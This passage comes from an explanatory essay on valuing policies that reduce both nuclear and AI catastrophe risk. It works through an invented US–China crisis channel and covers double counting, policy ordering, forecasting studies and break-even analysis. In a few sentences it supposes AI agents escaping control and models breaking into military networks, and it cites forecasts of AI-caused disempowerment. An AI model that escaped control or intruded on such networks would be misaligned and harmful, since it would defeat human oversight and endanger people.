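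| Route to catastrophe | First estimate | Already provided by the old hotline | Co-cost | Net reduction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear only | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |
| AI only | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Shared pathway | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

There is little evidence for either the co-cost or the gains, and EPA asks for equal effort on both. An analyst who demands proof of the harm but accepts a plausible story for the benefit will nearly always favour the channel.

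The two foundations' reports still overlap after these corrections. The nuclear foundation should now claim 0.25 and the AI foundation 0.29, which add up to 0.54. That total is 0.20 too high because both claims include the net gain on the shared pathway.

### Adding a launch-control commitment

Now suppose the governments also consider a binding commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which on its own would remove 60% of the risk on the shared pathway. The 60% figure is generous, because such a commitment would not keep an officer from believing a false AI warning. For simplicity, this part leaves out the channel's co-cost and its effects on other risks.

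The channel alone removes 0.25 of the original 0.50 points, and the commitment alone removes 0.30. If the commitment works equally well on the wars the channel would have stopped and the ones it would have missed, the two together remove 0.40. Adding their separate effects would give 0.55, which is more than the original total.

| Order | First policy removes | Second policy adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
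| Channel, then commitment | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Commitment, then channel | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The policy that comes second has less risk left to prevent, so its contribution depends on what came before it. The total reduction is the same in either order because it compares a world with neither policy to a world with both. The remaining risk is 0.50 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.10 points, whichever policy comes first.

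As with the bed nets and malaria drugs, the total depends on how much the two policies overlap and could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50. The order doesn't affect the total in any of these cases.

EPA faced this problem with two rules that it issued five days apart in March 2005. The first limited sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants, and the equipment that controlled them also captured mercury. The second limited mercury. Because the first rule was already final, analysts included its mercury reduction in the baseline, which made the second rule's contribution much smaller. If EPA had issued the rules in the opposite order, the mercury rule would presumably have received more of the credit for the same reduction.

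EPA says there is "no theoretically correct order" for analysing policies that an agency develops at the same time. It recommends choosing a reasonable order, stating it, and testing other orders if the choice matters. Its "adding-up condition" is that the benefits of several small rules should sum to the benefit of one large rule with the same requirements. Claims of 0.25 for the channel and 0.15 for the commitment meet this condition, but claims of 0.25 and 0.30 do not.

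A policy may also do nothing until another one is in place. Talks that define an "AI incident" might prevent no catastrophes until the channel opens, and the channel might be useless without the definition. EPA has faced this problem when valuing cleaner rivers. Some of its rules improved a stretch of river without making it clean enough for swimming, and a later rule might then make it swimmable. EPA can credit the earlier rule with part of the eventual benefit, but it then can't credit the later rule with all of it. If the funder of the talks claims 0.12 of the channel's 0.34 points, the channel's funders can claim only 0.22. If the channel never opens, the funder of the talks should withdraw its claim too.

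### When the channel only saves money

In the main example, the 0.09-point reduction in other AI risk happens only if the channel exists. Suppose instead that the governments have already funded technical teams that are certain to achieve this reduction by tracing and shutting down AI agents that escape control. The channel would then let the teams exchange records faster and work with fewer staff, saving $6 million over the decade.

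The AI risk is now the same with or without the channel, so the channel is credited with $6 million in avoided cost instead of a 0.09-point reduction in AI risk. The channel's total risk reduction falls from 0.34 to 0.25 points, and its cost falls from $32 million to $26 million. An analyst who deducts the $6 million and also keeps the 0.09 counts the channel's help to the teams twice. The power companies in *Ancillary benefits of reduced air pollution in the US* were in a similar position, because a carbon tax saved them money on equipment for meeting emission caps.

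But a pollution cap has legal force, and few safeguards against AI risk are as certain. A government can cut a technical team's budget or quietly abandon a promise. If a safeguard might not survive without the channel, some of the risk reduction is a real gain. So an advocate who claims the avoided cost should have to show that the safeguard would have gone ahead without the channel.

### Two foundations and one bill

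In the main case, the channel costs $32 million and removes 0.34 points of risk. Suppose each foundation could instead remove 0.01 points of its own risk for every $1 million it spent. The nuclear foundation would then pay up to $25 million for the channel, which removes 0.25 points of nuclear risk. The AI foundation would pay up to $29 million, because the channel removes 0.29 points of AI risk, so neither foundation would pay the full $32 million.

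Together, though, the two foundations have a case for funding the channel. It would remove 0.34 points, slightly more than the 0.32 points that $32 million would remove if spent on single-risk work. They could agree that the nuclear foundation pays $14 million and the AI foundation $18 million.

The combined account should show one cost of $32 million and one reduction of 0.34 points, or about $940,000 for each hundredth of a point. If each foundation compares only its own payment with the whole reduction in its own risk, the nuclear foundation will report $560,000 per hundredth and the AI foundation about $620,000. Both figures make the channel look much cheaper than it is. If each reports the full $32 million as its own spending, a reader who adds the two amounts will think the channel cost $64 million.

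The foundations should jointly pay at most $34 million, not the $54 million they get by adding $25 million and $29 million. The three ministries in the Malawi example could add what they were willing to pay because they were buying different things, such as fewer HIV infections and more schooling. The foundations are partly buying the same thing, since preventing one war on the shared pathway serves both their goals.

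To see what can go wrong, suppose the channel costs $45 million, with the nuclear foundation paying $20 million and the AI foundation $25 million. Each pays less than its limit. The table shows how many of 10,000 possible decades would contain each kind of catastrophe, so one decade equals 0.01 percentage points.

| Catastrophe | No new spending | $45m on the channel | $45m on single-risk work |
|---|---|---|---|
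| Nuclear only | 140 | 135 | 120 |
| AI only | 450 | 441 | 425 |
| Shared pathway | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| **All nuclear** | 190 | 165 | 170 |
| **All AI** | 500 | 471 | 475 |
| **Any catastrophe** | 640 | 606 | 595 |

The channel results in a lower nuclear count than single-risk work (165 against 170) and a lower AI count (471 against 475), but it leaves 11 more decades with a catastrophe. This is because preventing a war on the shared pathway lowers both counts but spares only one decade. Two foundations that each track only their own count could therefore agree to a joint project that leaves the world less safe than their separate projects would have.

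The foundations could solve this by each counting half of the shared gain when they negotiate. The nuclear foundation's reduction is then 0.15 points and the AI foundation's is 0.19, so their limits are $15 million and $19 million, which add up to the correct $34 million. The equal split is only a convention, and any split that adds up to the whole would give the same joint limit.

### Comparing the channel with other work

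At $32 million, the channel beats single-risk work by only 0.02 points. A co-cost of 0.08 instead of 0.05 would reverse the result, and so would a side benefit of the alternative. If the AI foundation's next-best option is testing models before release, the tests might also catch models that tend to break into military networks. If that removed another 0.03 points from the shared pathway, testing would remove 0.35 points for the same money and be the better choice, even though nobody had presented it as nuclear policy.

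An option's value therefore depends on how much total risk it removes for its cost, not on how many risks it reduces. A good single-risk project can remove more for the same cost than one that reduces both risks.

Baum and Barrett compare choosing among such options to packing a knapsack. The aim is to find the set of actions that fits the budget and leaves the lowest probability of catastrophe, which isn't always the set with the best individual actions. They add that risks and actions affect one another, so analysts should assess actions in groups.

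The launch-control commitment shows why. Suppose a $20 million campaign would secure the commitment, which would remove 0.30 points if there is no channel. Both the commitment and the channel are better per dollar than single-risk work, so a funder with $52 million might pay for both. Assume single-risk work keeps removing 0.01 points per $1 million and the channel's co-cost stays at 0.05 points with the commitment in place.

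| How to spend $52 million | Removed by the channel and commitment | Removed by single-risk work | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel and commitment | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Channel, and $20m on single-risk work | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| Commitment, and $32m on single-risk work | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Single-risk work only | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Each policy is worth funding alone, but funding both is worse than funding only one or neither. Once the commitment is in place, the channel adds only 0.19 points for its $32 million. A funder who added the separate estimates would expect 0.64 points from the pair and mistakenly fund both.

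Bundling can also hide a weak part of a single project. EPA wants analysts to assess each distinct provision of a rule separately as well as together. Suppose $5 million of the channel's budget pays for a backup link that removes 0.02 points. Spending that money on single-risk work instead would remove 0.05. Similarly, in the carbon tax study, the co-benefits of a $25 tax appeared to justify its total cost, but avoiding the last tonnes cost more than the co-benefits were worth.

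### What the account should contain

An account of a two-risk intervention should let a reader redo the calculation and see which entries determine the result. The last column shows what the foundations would enter for the $32 million channel.

| Entry | What it should state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which catastrophes count, whose losses count and over what period | Both risks, everyone affected, ten years |
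| Baseline | What would happen without the channel, including existing lines | 6.40% chance of any catastrophe |
| Nuclear-only effect | Reduction beyond the baseline | 0.05 points |
| AI-only effect | Reduction beyond the baseline | 0.09 points |
| Shared effect | Reduction on the shared pathway, entered once | 0.25 points |
| Co-costs | Any risk the channel adds, and on which route | 0.05 points, on the shared pathway |
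| Net effect | The three reductions minus the co-costs | 0.34 points |
| Other policies | What the channel adds if a related policy comes first | 0.19 points after a launch-control commitment |
| Avoided cost | Savings on safeguards that were already certain | None; $6 million if the technical teams were already certain |
| Programme cost | The full extra cost, entered once, and who pays it | $32 million, split $14 million and $18 million |
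| Best alternative | What the same money would achieve elsewhere, with side effects | 0.32 points from single-risk work |
| Effects without a number | Gains and harms nobody could estimate, and why | Smaller wars and hospital shutdowns prevented; secrets revealed in incident reports |
| Evidence | Where each number comes from | None; every number is an invention |

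## Estimating and valuing effects that have never been observed

The invented numbers in the account of the crisis channel would be hard to replace with real ones. Estimating the effects of a crisis channel takes the same steps as estimating those of a coal closure, but the evidence for each step is much weaker.

| Step | Coal closure | Crisis channel |
|---|---|---|
| Harm without the policy | Death records and pollution measurements | No catastrophe of either kind to count |
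| What the policy changes | Emissions from plants that have already closed | Whether officials report an incident and the other side answers; a few known cases |
| Effect on the danger | Air models that researchers can check against measurements | Whether a message changes a leader's decision; judgement |
| Effect on deaths | Cohort studies of people breathing cleaner and dirtier air | Whether a war would have followed, and how far it would have spread; judgement |
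| Value of each death prevented | Wage studies and surveys about small risks | The same studies, applied far outside the conditions they cover |

To estimate the benefit of a crisis channel, analysts would need a coefficient for how much it lowers the chance of war, like the one that links PM2.5 to deaths, but nobody has observed anything from which they could derive one.

Even the direction of an effect can be in doubt. Researchers agree that PM2.5 is harmful, though they disagree about how deadly it is. Experts on nuclear risk can disagree about whether a policy would help at all. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, about several policies, including ending the US president's power to launch nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval.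 Most participants thought this would lower the risk of nuclear catastrophe, but 8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters thought it would raise the risk, because it could slow the American response in a crisis and make deterrence less credible.

None of them thought a better crisis communications network would raise the risk. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but it isn't an observed effect, and the history of hotlines left Founders Pledge unsure either way.

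Climate policy also has co-benefits that are often nearer and better measured than its effect on the climate, so someone who distrusts climate models can still support closing a coal plant to protect people's lungs. Interventions that reduce both nuclear and AI risk lack this advantage, because neither effect is near or measurable enough to justify the intervention to someone who doubts the other.

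Some work on catastrophes does have a measurable benefit of this kind. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that preparing for an extreme pandemic also helps against one like COVID-19. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and by one estimate it cost the United States $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, a calculation that requires no forecast of an unprecedented event. The nearest equivalent for an AI channel is the small incident, such as a cyberattack on a hospital. If these become common, analysts could compare the damage before and after a channel opens, though they would learn little about nuclear war.

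### Forecasts of nuclear and AI catastrophe

Without observations, the best substitute is to ask well-informed people systematically for probabilities. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 forecasters. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, while the institute's later nuclear study, by Williams and colleagues, used a lower threshold of 10 million deaths. The table gives the median forecasts for nuclear weapons.

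| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies by 2030 (2022 tournament) | 1% | 0.5% |
| A tenth of humanity dies by 2050 (2022 tournament) | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| A tenth of humanity dies by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 8% | 4% |
| 10 million people die by 2045 (2024 study) | 5% | 1% |

A sample of the American public gave 10% for the last outcome, twice the experts' figure and ten times the superforecasters'.

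Superforecasters gave a 1% probability to a war killing 10 million people by 2045, but 1.8% to one killing about 800 million, a tenth of humanity, by 2050. The lower threshold should have the higher probability, because any war that kills 800 million people also kills 10 million. The two studies had different participants, and the later one covers fewer years, but an inconsistency this large suggests that twofold differences between these forecasts mean little. The tournament's expert figures also come from only 12 people.

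Waiting to see what happens does little to show whose forecast of a rare catastrophe is right. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues describe, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that outcome had an 80% chance under the 20% forecast and a 99% chance under a 1% forecast, so it favours the lower forecast by only about 1.2 to 1. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be checked against outcomes, and their skill may not carry over to questions like these.

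For AI, Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at 10% over a century. He multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. In a 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley warn that in an earlier survey, small changes in wording shifted researchers' answers implausibly. These estimates also predate several years of rapid progress in AI, and they concern outcomes much worse than the death of a tenth of humanity, so they are not directly comparable with the nuclear forecasts.

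The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists three kinds of current work, including expert panels on AI progress, structured collaboration between people who disagree about AI's future, and forecasts of what particular policies would do. The policy forecasts are the most useful for valuing a crisis channel. A forecast of how quickly AI will improve could help with the baseline, but it doesn't estimate the difference a channel would make.

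Forecasts about the shared pathway can mislead when they count only cases that become public. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker et al., 2022) asked experienced forecasters whether the United States and China would build neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, into their nuclear command systems by 2028. The question counted only cases that became public by 2038. The median answers were 20% for the United States and 15% for China, although the forecasters generally thought China more likely to do it. One forecaster gave China a 70% chance of doing it but only a 15% chance of the public finding out, while the figures for the United States were 60% and 35%. The medians are therefore lower than the chance the forecasters gave to AI entering nuclear command, and they reverse the order of the two countries.

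### Forecasts of what a policy would do

Williams and colleagues asked how particular policies would change the risk, which most surveys don't do. They recruited 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, nearly all of whom completed two surveys a month apart. The median participant spent nine hours on them. For each policy, participants estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if governments adopted it. The table shows the median reduction for the three policies participants expected to help most, and for all six together.

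| Policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% |
| National reviews of the risk of accidental nuclear use | 20% | 10% |
| AI risk assessment | 20% | 7% |
| All six policies | 50% | 42% |

The third row is a rare estimate of how much a policy on AI would reduce nuclear risk. Participants didn't estimate the policy's effect on the risk of AI catastrophe, so the row provides only one of the two estimates needed to assess an intervention that reduces both risks.

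The 25% for the crisis network describes a different project from a US–China AI channel. Participants imagined a secure network in which every nuclear-armed state took an active part. Some doubted that all of them would use it, or worried that a government might use it to spread false information. The study also had very few participants from East Asia, who might have had useful views on whether the Chinese government would answer.

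The groups disagree more than these percentages suggest, because they started from different estimates of the risk. The median expert's forecasts implied that the network would reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points, and the median superforecaster's implied 0.1. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.02 to 4.4 points, a 220-fold difference.

Participants' answers also give a rough test of whether the policies' effects overlap. The experts' separate reductions for the six policies add up to 94%. If the policies worked independently, together they would remove about 65% of the risk, but the median expert expected only 50%, which suggests that many saw the policies as preventing the same wars. The superforecasters' separate reductions add up to 43%, and independent policies would remove 36%, but they expected 42%. This is weak evidence, because medians from different questions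 don't have to combine neatly, but a funder who added up the experts' separate figures would claim far too much.

In the same study, the median participant would not change their forecast on learning that rival countries had held a summit. A continuing dialogue might achieve more than a summit, but this study doesn't provide evidence for that.

Adding forecasters might not narrow the range of estimates. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found extraordinary uncertainty about escalation and traced it mainly to deep disagreements about how escalation works, rather than to faults in forecasting. Its participants disagreed about the most likely routes to nuclear war, how much the original crisis matters, and whether leaders could control a war after the first nuclear strike. Averaging their answers would hide these disagreements without resolving them.

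### Extinction and indirect effects

The choice of outcome can matter even more than the choice of forecaster. One calculation written for donors multiplies a 1.3% yearly chance of a nuclear attack by a 4% chance that the attack leaves the world short of food and a one-in-a-million chance that the shortage kills everyone. This gives a yearly extinction risk of about 5 in 10 billion, which falls to about 6 in a trillion when combined with a still lower figure based on past wars. The same author puts the yearly chance of extinction from AI at 1 in 100,000, more than a million times higher, and concludes that donors who want to prevent extinction should fund work on AI.

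Much of this result depends on the one-in-a-million factor, which comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species (about a million years) rather than from a study of how people survive famine. If the right figure were one in a thousand, the first estimate would be a thousand times higher, though still small.

Another objection is that near-term extinction is the wrong measure, even if nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone. A war could affect which country builds advanced AI and which values shape the world afterwards. On this view, extinction in the next few decades makes up a much larger share of the total danger from AI than from nuclear war, so comparing only extinction unfairly favours AI work. The reply is that researchers barely understand these indirect effects, and that a donor who cares about them could probably influence AI more directly. A donor could also accept the objection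 and still spend far more on AI than on nuclear risk, because AI risk may be larger, nearer and more neglected.

If the objection is right, a nuclear war would make a later AI catastrophe more likely. A crisis channel that prevents the war could therefore also reduce AI risk, even if AI had no part in starting the war. This effect is distinct from the shared pathway, so an analyst who includes it needs a separate entry for it, and should probably leave it without a number until there is evidence for it beyond a plausible argument.

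### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Preventing a nuclear war is worth a great deal even if the war would leave survivors. Shulman and Thornley use ordinary benefit-cost analysis to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes for the sake of people now alive. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people.

They start with century-long risks of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Treating these as independent gives about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. They then consider a package of measures costing up to $400 billion over ten years, which they think would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 9 billion people alive, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The value of the package follows in four steps:

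0.1 points × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 points off each American's risk of death

0.055% × 330 million people ≈ 181,500 expected deaths prevented

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The $7 million is the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range for the value of a statistical life. The last step discounts the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, as if it all came at the end of the decade. Even with these cautious choices, the package passes the cost-benefit test. With the department's main value of $11.8 million, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

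The weakest input is the estimated reduction in risk. The paper defends its figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. This makes the claim clearer but adds no evidence for it. The paper also acknowledges that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

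Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, about $300 billion is for preventing pandemics, with up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI. The package could therefore pass a cost-benefit test because of vaccines and disease monitoring, even if some of the nuclear measures achieved nothing. It includes one intervention that addresses both nuclear and AI risk, a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but they list it under nuclear risk and don't estimate its effect separately.

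### When billions of people could die together

The value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks, so it doesn't measure what someone would pay to avoid certain death. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites research that estimated both amounts from data on about 8,000 people. The value of a statistical life was $8.4 million, but the payment to avoid certain death was only $447,000, because people can't pay more than they have.

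Shulman and Thornley's package changes each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800 over a decade, which is small enough for the value of a statistical life to be a reasonable measure. Martin and Pindyck defend using it for pandemics on similar grounds. It is harder to apply to policies that remove a large risk from everyone. At $7 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion. Martin and Pindyck warn that such a total can easily exceed everything a country will produce in 40 years. A government therefore can't use it as a spending limit.

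Deaths that happen together may also be worse than the same number spread out. The calculation treats 181,500 deaths in separate accidents as equal to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than 180 million Americans at once. The two are equal for someone who cares only about personal survival, but separate accidents leave behind surviving families and working hospitals and governments, which a catastrophe could destroy. The usual value placed on preventing a death probably leaves out much of that loss. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher value for deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, as EPA once recommended for cancer, because such deaths would be more unpleasant than traffic deaths. That adjustment would still leave out the collapse of society.

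Martin and Pindyck's model can give implausible results when the death toll is very high. It converts deaths into an equally bad fall in everyone's consumption. If 5% of people die, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu in Europe and the United States, the equivalent fall is 26% with a moderate aversion to risk. If 80% die, the equivalent fall is only 62%, even with a stronger aversion to risk. By that standard, losing two-thirds of one's income would be worse than an 80% chance of death, and few people would agree. The model also assumes that survivors consume as much as before, which was close to true after 1918 but would not be true after a war that killed billions.

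### Why separate values don't add up

Another problem arises even when two catastrophes are unrelated. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) finds that people would pay less to prevent both than the sum of what they would pay to prevent each alone. This is because people who have already paid to prevent one catastrophe have less money left and value each remaining dollar more. The difference isn't due to double counting, since no event is in both groups.

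Their simplest example has two periods. People consume 1 unit now and would consume 1 unit later, but each of two catastrophes will halve later consumption unless someone prevents it. Welfare is:

welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later)

If both catastrophes happen, later consumption is 0.25 and welfare is −5. Preventing one for free would raise welfare to −3, so people could give up as much as 40% of their consumption in both periods to prevent it before welfare fell back to −5. Preventing both for free would raise welfare to −2, so they could give up as much as 60%, which is less than the 80% we get by adding the figures for preventing each one alone.

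Evaluating two projects together rather than separately can change the decision. Suppose preventing each of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption, and people would pay 40% to prevent either one alone. Each project then looks worthwhile by itself. But preventing one gives welfare of −4.62 and preventing both gives −4.73, so the best choice is to prevent only one.

The error is small when projects are few and cheap compared with the economy. In the same example, if preventing each catastrophe were worth 1% of consumption, preventing both would be worth 1.98% instead of 2%. But many small projects can add up to a large one. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, society faces a long list of catastrophes, and preventing each one is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%. Every prevention project would pass an ordinary benefit-cost test, but society should stop after preventing 17 catastrophes.

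A crisis channel that costs tens of millions of dollars is far too small for this to matter. It would matter if advocates for nuclear safety, AI safety and pandemic prevention each asked for several per cent of national income on the basis of a separate analysis.

Martin and Pindyck also consider a policy that prevents two kinds of catastrophe, such as nuclear and biological terrorism. They merge the events it would prevent into a single stream and compare that stream with a single cost. The two foundations' combined account does essentially the same thing. Martin and Pindyck assume that the catastrophes occur independently, so an analyst would have to enter wars on the shared pathway as a third type of event.

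### What an analyst can report instead

The first improvement is to publish a range and identify which group gave each estimate. For the crisis network, that means reporting 0.1 points from superforecasters and 0.85 from experts, along with the spread within each group. An average of about 0.5 would be misleading because it reflects neither group's estimate. The range should also include zero, since 11% of the experts and 5% of the superforecasters thought the network would make no difference.

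Break-even analysis can then show whether the disagreement matters. Shulman and Thornley's package costs $400 billion, and they value a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk at $646 billion, so the package breaks even if it reduces risk by about 0.06 percentage points, or roughly 3% of the 1.85% risk they assume. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the package would have to remove a third of that risk to break even, which is much harder to believe.

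The crisis network is a closer example. Williams and colleagues asked participants to imagine giving a nonprofit $500 million to get it adopted. The median expert thought this would raise the chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. Suppose a nuclear catastrophe would kill 10 million people and preventing one expected death is worth $7 million. The grant would then have to prevent about 71 expected deaths to justify its cost. Since it adds only 10 percentage points to the chance of adoption, the network itself would have to prevent about 710 expected deaths, which means lowering the risk of catastrophe by about 0.007 percentage points. The superforecasters' estimate of the reduction is 14 times that and the experts' is about 120 times, so either estimate would justify the grant even though they differ widely.

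Many of the victims could live in countries for which analysts would assign a lower value to each life. At $700,000 per life, the network would have to remove 0.07 points to break even. The experts' estimate is still well above this, but the superforecasters' is only just above it. The example also leaves out discounting and what governments would spend to build and run the network, either of which could raise the break-even point above the superforecasters' estimate. If analysts publish the break-even point, readers can judge whether the network could reach it.

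Keeping separate lines in the account of the crisis channel also helps here, because the evidence for each may differ. Most entries would rate "speculative" on the scale Davis and colleagues used for air pollution models, but a hotline has some history, unlike an AI incident channel.

Listing benefits on separate lines lets a funder compare options with and without the weaker claim. In the invented account, the channel removes 0.34 points of risk, and the best alternative removes 0.32 for the same money. Without the AI-only benefit of 0.09 points, the channel removes only 0.25, less than the alternative. The funder would then know that the choice depends on the claim with the least evidence. If the channel had still removed more risk than the alternative, the funder could have approved it without settling the argument about AI.

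### Whether to use numbers at all

Some people would prefer not to put numbers on these effects. Williams and colleagues say that nuclear specialists have been cautious about assigning probabilities, which is understandable when nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. They also concede that a number can suggest more certainty than its author has. EPA similarly complained of false precision in its own health estimates. The danger is greater here because a donor can put a guess about a crisis channel in the same spreadsheet as a measured result from a malaria trial, where the two will look alike.

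The main argument for using numbers anyway is that verbal estimates rest on the same guesses and make them harder to see. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba at 30%, but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers' interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. An advocate who says a channel could "significantly reduce" both nuclear and AI risk leaves at least as much room for misunderstanding.

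Williams and colleagues also cite research in which rounding precise forecasts into broad categories made them less accurate. That research used questions about world politics whose answers later became known, so it is weaker support for precise forecasts of nuclear war.

Leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement, as with the deaths that EPA stopped pricing. A foundation that rejects a channel because nobody can measure its effect has in practice treated the effect as small, and one that funds it has treated the effect as large enough to justify the grant. The case for withholding a single figure is strongest when people disagree about the direction of the effect. The median expert expected the policy on the president's launch authority to reduce risk by 10%, but it is more informative to report that 64% of experts expected a reduction, 28% no change and 8% an increase.
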